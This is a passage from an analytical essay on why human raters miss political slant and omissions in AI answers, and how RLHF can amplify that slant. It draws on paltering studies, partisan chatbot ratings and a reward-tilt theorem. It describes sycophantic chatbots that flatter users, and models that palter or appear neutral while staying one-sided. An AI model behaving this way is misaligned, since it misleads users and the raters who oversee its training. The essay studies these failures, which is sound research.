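An omission is harder still to spot when a true statement fills the gap. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes this as paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. It distinguishes paltering from an ordinary lie and from a lie by omission, which is staying silent while someone holds a false belief. In one example, a car has twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives smoothly and started last week at −5°F.

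People easily recognise paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, when they have the facts. After reading definitions of three kinds of deception, 100 people correctly classified an average of 2.58 out of three palters, about the same as for the other two kinds. So raters could probably follow an instruction to penalise paltering, provided they knew the relevant facts that an answer left out.

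In a face-to-face negotiation, people who didn't know the facts almost never detected paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Eighty students each played the owner of a plot of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial development. The buyer, an assistant trained by the researchers, always planned a commercial development, and the sellers' instructions prompted them to ask directly about the buyer's plans. Depending on the group, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

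| Buyer's reply | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The true reply misled people nearly as well as the lie did, even though a careful listener could have noticed that it didn't answer the question. Right afterwards, sellers trusted the buyer about equally in all three groups. They then opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plan, and their trust fell sharply if the buyer had paltered or lied. They rated the paltering buyer's honesty at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the truthful one. Sellers disapproved of paltering only after this disclosure, and people rating AI answers don't get one.

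Francesca Gino, one of this paper's five authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. Her four co-authors set out who handled this paper's data in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*. Three of them say she had no part in collecting data for the negotiation experiment, and the fourth says he doesn't know. The same three say she was involved in only one of the paper's studies, a survey of 184 executives, 52% of whom said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations.

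The slanted rent answer says that developers "claim" the cap "might" discourage "some" building. This sentence works like the buyer's reply and appears where the 30% fall should be. A rater who remembers to check whether the answer deals with building will find that it does, and may move on. If the other answer in the pair gives the figure, the word "might" will look evasive. If both answers hedge in the same way, the rater may conclude that nobody has any data. A model could write such a sentence without intending to mislead, but the omission would be just as hard for the rater to notice.

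### The same facts in a different order

Information can be slanted without leaving anything out. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) gave people a mock search engine with the same 30 real web pages on one topic, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages favouring one side first, another saw those favouring the other side first, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. Across three experiments, 1,137 Americans without strong views searched for up to 15 minutes on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay.

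| Topic | People choosing the favoured view, before and after | Relative increase | People who noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 124 to 155 of 246 | 25.0% | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 136 to 178 of 286 | 30.9% | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 135 to 159 of 252 | 17.8% | 28.6% |

The researchers emphasise percentages relative to the number of people who held the favoured view at the start. As shares of everyone in the biased groups, the increases are about 13, 15 and 10 percentage points. Preferences moved by about one point on an 11-point scale. That is still a large effect for a single search session.

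The measure of noticing is more careful than most because the researchers asked only whether anything about the experiment had bothered people, without mentioning bias. However, the published figures cover only the two biased groups, so they don't show how often people who saw the alternating results wrongly reported bias.

Noticing the bias didn't clearly protect people from it. Opinions moved furthest on the topic where the most people noticed bias. Epstein and Li also cite an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 people, in which the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted further than those who didn't. They suggest that people may trust computer output too much. A simpler explanation is that people who read more of the top-ranked pages had more chance to notice the slant and to be influenced by it. As with the partisan chatbots, researchers didn't randomly assign people to notice the bias.

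There are other reasons to be cautious about this research. The 2024 paper calls itself a close replication, but Epstein also led the original work, and he wrote or co-wrote eight of the 15 papers it cites as full or partial replications. The data date from 2016. The participants came from an online work platform and had no strong opinions, and the researchers didn't check whether the shifts lasted. The basic effect is plausible, and several other teams have reported versions of it, but its size outside the laboratory is uncertain.

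A search page also differs from a chatbot's answer because people open only some of the links, whereas a rater can read all of a short answer. A voice assistant is closer to a chatbot, and *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) simulated one as part of a series of experiments with 1,736 people. A single biased reply about two Australian politicians shifted voting preferences by more than 40%, and several replies with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%. Simple steps to disguise the bias reduced awareness of it to almost nothing, but the shifts were still large. The participants knew very little about either politician, so these effects are probably close to the largest one could expect.

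A rater who compares two answers by listing their facts would miss this kind of slant. An answer could spend four sentences on the tenants' gains and mention the fall in building only in a subordinate clause at the end. A balanced answer would contain the same facts. To notice the slant, the rater would have to compare how much space and prominence each answer gives to each side. If both answers presented the facts in the same order, the rater would have no contrast to notice.

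### Objections raised in order to dismiss them

Research on persuasion suggests that asking raters whether an answer mentions both sides, a natural remedy for missing arguments, could reward a more effective kind of slant. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his earlier meta-analysis of experiments comparing one-sided messages with messages that discuss objections. Across 42 studies, messages that raised and rebutted objections were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without rebutting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones (−0.05).

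These effects are very small. With a correlation of 0.08, a random reader of the rebutting message would be more persuaded than a random reader of the one-sided message about 54 or 55 times in 100. The effects also vary a lot between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed all 107 studies together, with 20,111 participants, and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. They estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. Their analysis combines the two kinds of two-sided message, which have opposite effects, but it still gives reason not to expect a rebuttal to help every time.

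For raters, credibility may matter more than persuasion. On topics other than advertising, readers also found messages that rebutted objections more credible than one-sided ones. A rater asked to pick the more trustworthy or balanced answer could easily choose one that mentions the other side only to rebut it.

A third answer about rents gives the tenants' figures, followed by: "Applications to build rental flats fell by 30%, but interest rates rose over the same years, so the cap is not to blame." It includes the most important missing figure, and the evidence appears to have been weighed. The slant is in the claim that the cap is not to blame, since rising interest rates might explain all of the fall, some of it or very little. The balanced answer's conclusion is only that the cap may not explain the whole fall.

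A rater who sees the third answer next to the balanced one has to judge how far each goes beyond the evidence, which takes more thought than spotting a missing figure. The third answer would look like the balanced one if the rater saw it next to the original slanted answer. The rater would learn about the fall in building, but only together with a reason to disregard it.

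## When raters are asked to judge slant, whose slant do they see?

A developer could add a question to the rating form asking whether the answer favours one side and, if so, which. People can answer this with some success. In a very large study, Democrats and Republicans saw the same political lean in many chatbots' answers. But people's own views also affect how they judge slant, and they seldom see it in an AI that agrees with them, so the scores would depend on who the raters were.

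### What 10,007 Americans saw

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. The topics included school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that the researchers then showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who judged which way each one leaned. This produced 180,126 judgements, or about 18 per person.

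*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans and Democrats both saw this lean, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived lean, four times that of Google's. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral.

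Newer models have since replaced these and the ranking has changed, so the research is better evidence of what people can perceive than of how today's chatbots lean. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run, from late summer 2025, in which Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was rated furthest left. Even Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models whose ratings Hall breaks down by party.

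Some of the slant was overt. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave an answer in favor of abolition, on the grounds that execution allows no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and the question of whether the penalty deters crime. People rated it as left-leaning. Some may have noticed these omissions, but the answer also took a side openly.

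Westwood and his colleagues also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less slant and rated the answers more highly, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers contained more words like "balance", "complex" and "careful". One, from a Google model, also gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty, which is a real improvement. It is unclear how much of the effect came from better arguments and how much from cautious wording. If the wording caused much of it, a model could look neutral by calling an issue complex before making the same one-sided case.

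Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted, ahead of answers that favoured their own party. This looks encouraging for preference training, because if people mark down any slant they notice, a reward model fitted to their choices should learn to do the same. But the result may be partly circular, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The experiment with neutral instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the answers themselves.

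People can also mistake accuracy for slant. Hall told Harrison that a correct answer may not seem neutral, and that just sounding like someone who sticks to the facts might come across as bias. He and his colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because their questions are mostly about values that facts cannot settle, and members of both parties saw the slant.

The first reason is stronger than the second. A Democrat can say that an answer favours Democrats and still think it is right. Noticing that an answer helps one side is different from judging that it treats the other side unfairly, and if raters are asked only which side an answer favours, their responses will mix the two. The researchers plan to repeat the work on questions with clear factual answers, which should show how much this matters.

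However, the lean people perceive is probably at least partly real. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, tested chatbots with four measures that need no raters, such as comparing the chatbots' language with that of members of Congress, and reported that most leaned left.

### Bias against one's own side

People on opposite sides of a conflict can watch the same news and each find it biased against them, which is called the hostile media effect. In a study published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students American television reports about the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. The effect tends to be stronger in people who know more about the subject, so hiring well-informed raters might make it worse.

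On many questions, Democrats saw a Democratic lean in the chatbots' answers. The hostile media effect alone would have led them to see a Republican lean, so they must have been responding to something besides their own politics. The effect does fit the size of the gap between the parties, with Republicans seeing a stronger left lean than Democrats did.

People's expectations also influence the slant they report. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read the warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party were more likely than others to say afterwards that it was. This was true in both parties, and the warning left no significant difference between them. The question was about ChatGPT in general, so some people may simply have repeated what they had read. Still, a rater who has heard that a company's model is "woke" could easily mark its answers as left-leaning.

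Westwood and his colleagues guarded against this by hiding the models' names. Participants may still have expected any AI to lean left, but that would have affected every model's score in roughly the same way, so it couldn't explain why Google's models scored close to neutral and OpenAI's did not. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than each model's distance from neutral.

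### When agreement looks like objectivity

People may not see bias in their own favour, which is the reverse of the hostile media effect. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with three experiments on 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to affirm the participant's view and another to question it and open them up to other perspectives. A third version had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, along with newer models.

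People saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. They also preferred the chatbots that agreed, and talking to these left them with more extreme and more certain views. The third experiment tested agreement backed by facts separately from agreement alone. One-sided facts were the main reason views became more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable.

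The agreeing chatbot was at least as one-sided as the disagreeing one, and arguably more so, since only the disagreeing one was instructed to bring in other perspectives. Raters who judged this way would give better slant scores to the chatbot that told them what they already believed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found a related pattern in personal disputes. In one experiment, 800 people described a real conflict to a chatbot over eight rounds. Half used a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and half used one instructed to treat it as unjustified. People rated the agreeing chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality. In written comments, they called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one.

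The equal praise for the two chatbots shows that people failed to spot a tilt in either direction. It doesn't show how they would have described a balanced chatbot, because neither one was balanced. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, participants readily called the disagreeing chatbot biased. People may be quicker to suspect bias in an argument about gun control than in advice about a friend, or they may report it more when a survey asks about it directly.

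The agreeing chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's perspective. Its users still rated the responses highly, even though they knew the other person had a view and so had a better chance of noticing the omission than a rater who has never heard of landlords selling capped flats.

People can recognise agreement when a survey asks about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked participants to rate chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They rated the highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher overall than the less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. So people may notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them but not consider this bias. Asking raters whether an answer simply goes along with the user may work better than asking whether it is biased.

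An AI answer can slant toward a user's side without openly agreeing with them. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project asked 160 Americans to put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, as scored by two AI judges. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote. A shift this tiny may not matter much for a single answer, but users are least likely to report this kind of slant because it is subtle and favours their side.

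### Would trained annotators agree?

Training raters helps with the clearer cases. Cheng and colleagues had two trained students label whether AI answers endorsed what a user had done. When the students had to choose between explicit endorsement and explicit disapproval, they agreed on 84% of answers. When they could also choose "implicitly endorses" or "neutral", agreement fell to 49%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.67 to 0.31. Most disagreements were over whether an answer was neutral or implicitly endorsed the user's action.

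The same difficulty arises in research on news. Timo Spinde and colleagues found that trained experts agreed more than crowd workers about which sentences in news articles were biased, but still disagreed often. In the slanted answer about rents, most annotators would probably mark the sentence about what a decent city does. They would be less likely to agree about the word "just", and they couldn't mark the missing 30% if they were labelling sentence by sentence.

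Experts may be less willing than novices to admit that something has influenced them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted this, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement. Professional raters might be just as sure that their politics had no effect on their scores.

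High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. Ten raters with the same politics could agree closely about which answers are neutral because they all miss the same slant.

### Neutral compared with what?

Even perfectly perceptive raters would need a standard to compare an answer with. A 2026 dispute over a *Washington Post* test shows how much the choice of standard matters. The newspaper asked six AI models about divisive political issues and counted how often they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time.

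The *Post* concluded that the chatbots' political leanings can conflict with their makers' promises, as quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. A company that advertises neutrality has little ground to object when someone counts how often its model gives both sides.

Critics objected to how the *Post* posed its questions. Its instructions limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for two arguments, and required language suitable for a ninth-grader. One critic reran the test, removing these conditions step by step. In the last step, he also dropped questions on which one party's supposed position had little support, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

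| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| The same, on questions with real support on both sides | 16% | 0% |

The instructions account for much of the original result. A very short answer can still be informative, because it shows which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, and some people read only a chatbot's first sentence. But it is weak evidence of how one-sided a normal answer is.

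The lean also remained in the rerun. The critic had AI models score the final set of answers for any preference between the two sides' arguments. About 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left's arguments, though only 21% failed to give the right's arguments serious consideration. So an answer can pass a test for mentioning both sides and still be slanted, like the third answer about rents. The AI scores warrant some caution because Hall reports that AI graders often disagree with people about political slant.

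The dispute over method reflects three different ideas of what neutral means. One is closeness to public opinion. The Decoder points out that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. By this standard, their answers lean left even if their arguments are good.

The political centre differs between countries, though, so a model could easily be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Models from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out. The method was quite different from those of the American studies, so the results aren't directly comparable.

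The political centre also moves over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that all but Grok had changed little in response to Washington's shifting politics. If a party's views shift, raters from that party may see a growing slant in chatbot answers that have stayed the same.

A second standard is expert opinion. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the *Post*'s test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so giving them equal support would mean treating facts or basic rights as negotiable. This is a good objection to requiring balance on factual questions. It is weaker on the death penalty or taxes for the wealthy, where experts can estimate a policy's effects but have no special authority over how to weigh them. It also treats human rights like scientific consensus,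 although people who accept the same rights often disagree about what follows from them.

The third is equal treatment, giving each side's case the same care. It avoids having to find the centre of public opinion, but someone must still decide which cases deserve that care. Gemini, the most balanced model in the *Post*'s test, was also the only one to offer an argument for military conquest. Some readers will find that even-handed and others absurd.

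The critic's solution was to keep only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Using public opinion to decide where equal treatment applies is a sensible way to exclude fringe positions, but it would also count a well-established fact as contested if enough members of one party rejected it. People who agree on which questions to include can still disagree about what equal treatment requires. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, two AI graders with the same instructions disagreed over pairs of answers that helped both sides but made a more persuasive case for one.

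The standards can conflict even on a single answer. Suppose that 65% of the people in the fictional city want to keep the rent cap. An answer that followed public opinion would lean toward the cap, while one that followed most economists would lean against it, at least on housing supply. The balanced answer comes closest to equal treatment. A rater who sees only the word "slanted" on a form could reasonably use any of the three standards.

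A developer could at least say which one it has chosen. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, similarly asks for more clarity about the companies' current value systems.

### What the question would measure

A simple model shows how raters' own politics would affect the scores. Put each answer on a scale from −1 (clearly left) to +1 (clearly right) and call its position $a$. Put each rater on the same scale at position $p$. If raters judge partly from where they stand, the slant they perceive is

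$$s = a - kp,$$

where $k$ is 0 for a rater whose politics make no difference and 1 for a rater who treats their own position as the centre. Suppose that Democrats are at −1, Republicans are at +1 and $k$ is 0.4. These numbers are invented, and real raters vary much more.

A perfectly balanced answer then looks slightly right-leaning to Democrats (+0.4) and slightly left-leaning to Republicans (−0.4), as the hostile media effect predicts. An answer at −0.4 looks neutral to Democrats, who agree with it, and strongly left-leaning to Republicans (−0.8). So the same shift can make raters see balanced text as biased against their side and miss slant that favors it.

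If the pool has equal numbers of raters from each party, the errors cancel and a balanced answer averages zero. If the pool is three-quarters Democratic, a balanced answer averages +0.2, and an answer has to lean left, at −0.2, to average zero. Training toward a score of zero would then teach the model to lean left, even if every rater were sincere. A mostly Republican pool would teach it to lean right.

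The errors cancel only if raters report the direction of the slant. If they report only whether an answer is slanted, Democrats and Republicans may both call a balanced answer slanted for opposite reasons, and balancing the pool does not reduce these false alarms. Keeping only the three judgements that agree most, as NVIDIA did, can also undo a balanced pool, because a group of three Democrats and two Republicans will often be left with only the Democrats' scores.

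Comparisons are safer if raters are asked which answer is further left, rather than which is more neutral. Suppose one answer has a slant of −0.5 and another has a slant of +0.2. In this model, all raters agree that the first is further left, because their own position shifts both scores equally. But if they are asked which is more neutral, Democrats will choose the first and Republicans the second. A mostly Democratic pool would therefore prefer the first answer, even though it is further from the centre.

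In this model, agreement between the parties is useful evidence of slant because Democrats see a left lean only in answers to the left of −0.4. When they and Republicans both report one, the raters' own politics are unlikely to be the whole cause. A developer could give most weight to slant that both parties see, which would catch the more obvious cases but miss milder slant that only one party notices.

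Even an equal mix of Democratic and Republican raters would judge how far an answer is from the midpoint between two American parties. That is a form of the public-opinion standard, and it does not measure whether an answer is accurate or leaves out something important. The midpoint would also be an odd choice of centre for a chatbot with users in many countries.

Raters' politics would affect their judgments less if the questions were narrower. Researchers could ask raters whether an answer gives the main reasons against the view it favours, or whether it hedges one side's evidence more than the other's. Raters can check the hedging from the text alone, but they need to know the main reasons to judge whether the answer includes them.

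## How does slant that raters miss enter the reward?

Raters can't choose an answer for slant they don't notice, but they can still favor slanted answers for other qualities. If slanted answers are also clearer, raters will choose them for their clarity, and the reward model will learn to reward the slant along with the clarity. Unnoticed slant has no effect on training only if slanted and balanced answers are equally good in every way that raters do notice.

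### When training makes a trait more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a trait more common. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but their central theorem holds for any trait that can be scored in each answer. It can therefore be applied to slant, although they don't do this.

The theorem starts from the usual aim of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model. If training could set the probability of every possible answer freely, the best solution would be

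$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

This multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. The inverse temperature $\eta$ measures optimisation pressure.

Now let $g$ be 1 for a slanted answer and 0 for a balanced one. Training changes the share of slanted answers by

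$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where the covariance runs over the answers that the starting model would give. It is positive when slanted answers tend to have larger values of $e^{\eta r}$ than balanced ones, and in that case training makes slant more common. The reason for their higher reward makes no difference.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1 + \eta r$, and the share of slanted answers changes by roughly $\eta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$, where $p$ is the starting share and $\Delta$ is the reward tilt. The share therefore rises if the tilt is positive and falls if it is negative. The change is small if the starting model almost never slants its answers, because training then has few slanted answers to reinforce.

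The effect of strong optimisation is harder to predict from the average reward, because $e^{\eta r}$ gives most of the weight to the answers with the highest rewards. A few slanted answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low rewards.

### From choices to the tilt

The tilt in the reward comes from mixed pairs, which compare a slanted answer with a balanced one. A comparison between two slanted answers can show which is clearer, but not whether slanted answers deserve more reward than balanced ones. If a model slants 20% of its answers and the developer draws pairs at random, only 32% of the pairs are mixed.

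Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, the tilt equals the average log-odds that a slanted answer wins a mixed pair. Suppose slanted answers win 55% of mixed pairs, all slanted answers share one reward, and all balanced answers share another. The tilt is then $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20, and training multiplies the odds of a slanted answer by $e^{0.20\eta}$.

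| Inverse temperature | Slanted share if slanted answers win 55% of mixed pairs | Slanted share if they win 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |

These pressures aren't extreme compared with those in the paper, which calculates results for inverse temperatures from 1 to 100. A slight preference that would be hard to detect in 100 comparisons can more than triple the share of slanted answers.

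The shares stay the same even if rewards vary within each group, as long as both groups have the same spread and the slanted group's rewards average 0.20 higher.

The spread of rewards within each group does matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. If rewards are identical within each group, any tilt, however small, raises the slanted share to 97% when N is 16, as in the earlier best-of-N example. If rewards within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the share reaches only about 26%, because other qualities usually decide which answer scores highest.

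A real reward model won't fit the raters' choices perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues calculate how large its errors can be before the result fails. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs are between 20% and 80%, and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, a tilt of 0.20 in the raters' choices still produces a tilt of at least 0.07 in the reward. With larger errors, that minimum is no longer guaranteed, and the tilt in the reward could even change sign.

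### Tests on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses, wrongly, that it can. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

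They then used the reward model to make best-of-N selections from a different model's ordinary answers. Increasing N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less common on the others, as the theorem predicts.

The prediction is less impressive because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the tilt was measured on answers that one model wrote to specification, and it still predicted the drift in another model's natural answers, which wasn't guaranteed.

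The study has two other weaknesses. The researchers produced the agreeing and correcting answers with different instructions, so the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging tone rather than agreement. The reward models were also small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers note that deployed systems often use much larger ones. A developer could test for slant the same way, by writing slanted and balanced answers to each political question, matched for tone and length, and comparing their average reward scores.

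### Slant raters miss and slant they like

If slant is unrelated to anything raters notice, slanted answers win half of their comparisons with unslanted answers. Raters will make mistakes in both directions, but these mistakes don't systematically push the model toward or away from slant.

Random mistakes weaken the reward signal as a whole. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 16% of comparisons halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for one reward model, while another required 33%.

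Swapping half of the labels removed all information about quality from them, but one reward model's scores then correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39, up from 0.16). This could slightly favour balanced answers, since covering two sides often takes more words than covering one.

The result changes if slant tends to accompany better writing, as it does in the crisp slanted answer about rents. The size of the advantage this gives slanted answers is uncertain, but people's preferences for style give some idea. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the worked example. When only one used a structured format such as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

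Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences in these choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or length. Across five features, containing more of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences but −0.12 with people's. If the same happens with the features that accompany slant, the reward could favor slanted answers more than the raters' choices alone would imply.

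Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that optimising for reward amplified political and other biases that accompanied better answers. They also found that a bias toward using one particular word did not grow when it had no link to quality. They leave open whether such amplification happens in ordinary training.

Raters may also like slant that favours their own side. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. On average, their approval was less than 10% lower than that of one-sided answers that agreed with the participant.

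That loss is modest, which suggests that a balanced chatbot need not be unpopular. But the worked example shows that even a modest preference can cause a large drift. The figure for the loss comes from ordinary people rating one answer at a time, so it can't be converted directly into a win rate.

The effect depends on the mix of raters, as it does with direct scores for slant, and a pool that leans one way would reward slant in that direction. Stray and colleagues found that balanced answers most often came closest to pleasing both sides of an issue equally. If people mostly rate answers to their own questions, the model may instead learn to agree with each user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement rewards sycophancy more than having someone else rate the answers, but they haven't tested it.

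Asking raters about fairness instead of approval might make little difference. Stray and colleagues asked participants about approval, bias, fairness, how well the answer summarised the issue and whether it included their own view. Responses to the five questions were strongly correlated, and all five gave similar results.

### How much noticing is enough?

Suppose that raters who miss the slant choose the slanted answer 55% of the time, as before, while those who notice it choose it only 30% of the time. If raters notice the slant in a share $d$ of mixed pairs, the slanted answer wins

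$$0.55(1-d) + 0.30d$$

of them. This equals one half when $d$ is 0.2, so noticing slant in 20% of comparisons is enough to cancel the tilt.

| Comparisons in which raters notice the slant | Slanted answers' win rate | Reward tilt | Slanted share at inverse temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 0.20 | 65% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 30% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 8% |
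| 40% | 45% | −0.20 | 3% |

Optimisation can reduce slant as well as increase it, so raters who notice somewhat more than the 20% threshold can nearly eliminate the slant. This is hopeful, because 20% is not a demanding target. Over half of the people who used Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots said the models were biased.

The threshold is higher if noticing the slant has less effect on raters' choices. If raters who notice it still choose the slanted answer 45% of the time, perhaps because it is clearer, then raters have to notice the slant in half of all comparisons to remove the tilt. If noticing only makes them indifferent between the two answers, they have to notice it in every comparison.

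False alarms also raise the detection rate needed for training to reduce slant. Suppose a balanced answer loses 25 points when wrongly flagged, the same as a slanted answer loses when correctly flagged. The detection rate must then exceed the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points. The suspicious raters described earlier flag 70% of slanted answers and 65% of balanced ones, a gap of only 5 percentage points. At an inverse temperature of 10, training on their ratings would raise the slanted share from 20% to 53%. Training on the ratings of the cautious raters, who flag 40% of slanted answers but only 5% of balanced ones, would lower it to about 5%.

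Blatant slant is easier to spot than subtle slant, but the calculation so far assumes that raters are equally likely to catch every slanted answer. Suppose half of the slanted answers are blatant and win only 10% of their comparisons with balanced answers, while the other half are subtle and win 55%. Raters then reject slanted answers about two-thirds of the time, and the average tilt is strongly negative, at −1.0.

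The total share of slanted answers falls from 20% to 14% at an inverse temperature of 1, then rises to 25% at 5 and 48% at 10. At 10, almost no blatantly slanted answers remain, and nearly all the slant is subtle. Light training would therefore look successful on any test that counts slanted answers, even though heavier training on the same reward would more than double their original share.

Shapira and colleagues warn more generally that the average reward gap may not predict the effect of strong optimisation. They also show that a high win rate doesn't guarantee a positive tilt, since rare but heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. To predict where training will lead, a developer should therefore look at the highest-scoring slanted answers as well as the average gap.

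### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

Adding raters reduces the effect of mistakes that differ from person to person, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. If slanted answers win 55% of their pairings with unslanted ones, 100 independent choices estimate that figure to within about five points, and 10,000 estimate it to within half a point. With more choices, the reward model therefore learns the raters' preference for slanted answers more precisely.

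Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about a different kind of error. They suggest that strain from long hours and upsetting material might make raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a share $f$ of judgements comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing such an answer by $\delta$, the overall preference shifts by $f\delta$, however many raters there are. For example, if strain affects 20% of judgements and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%.

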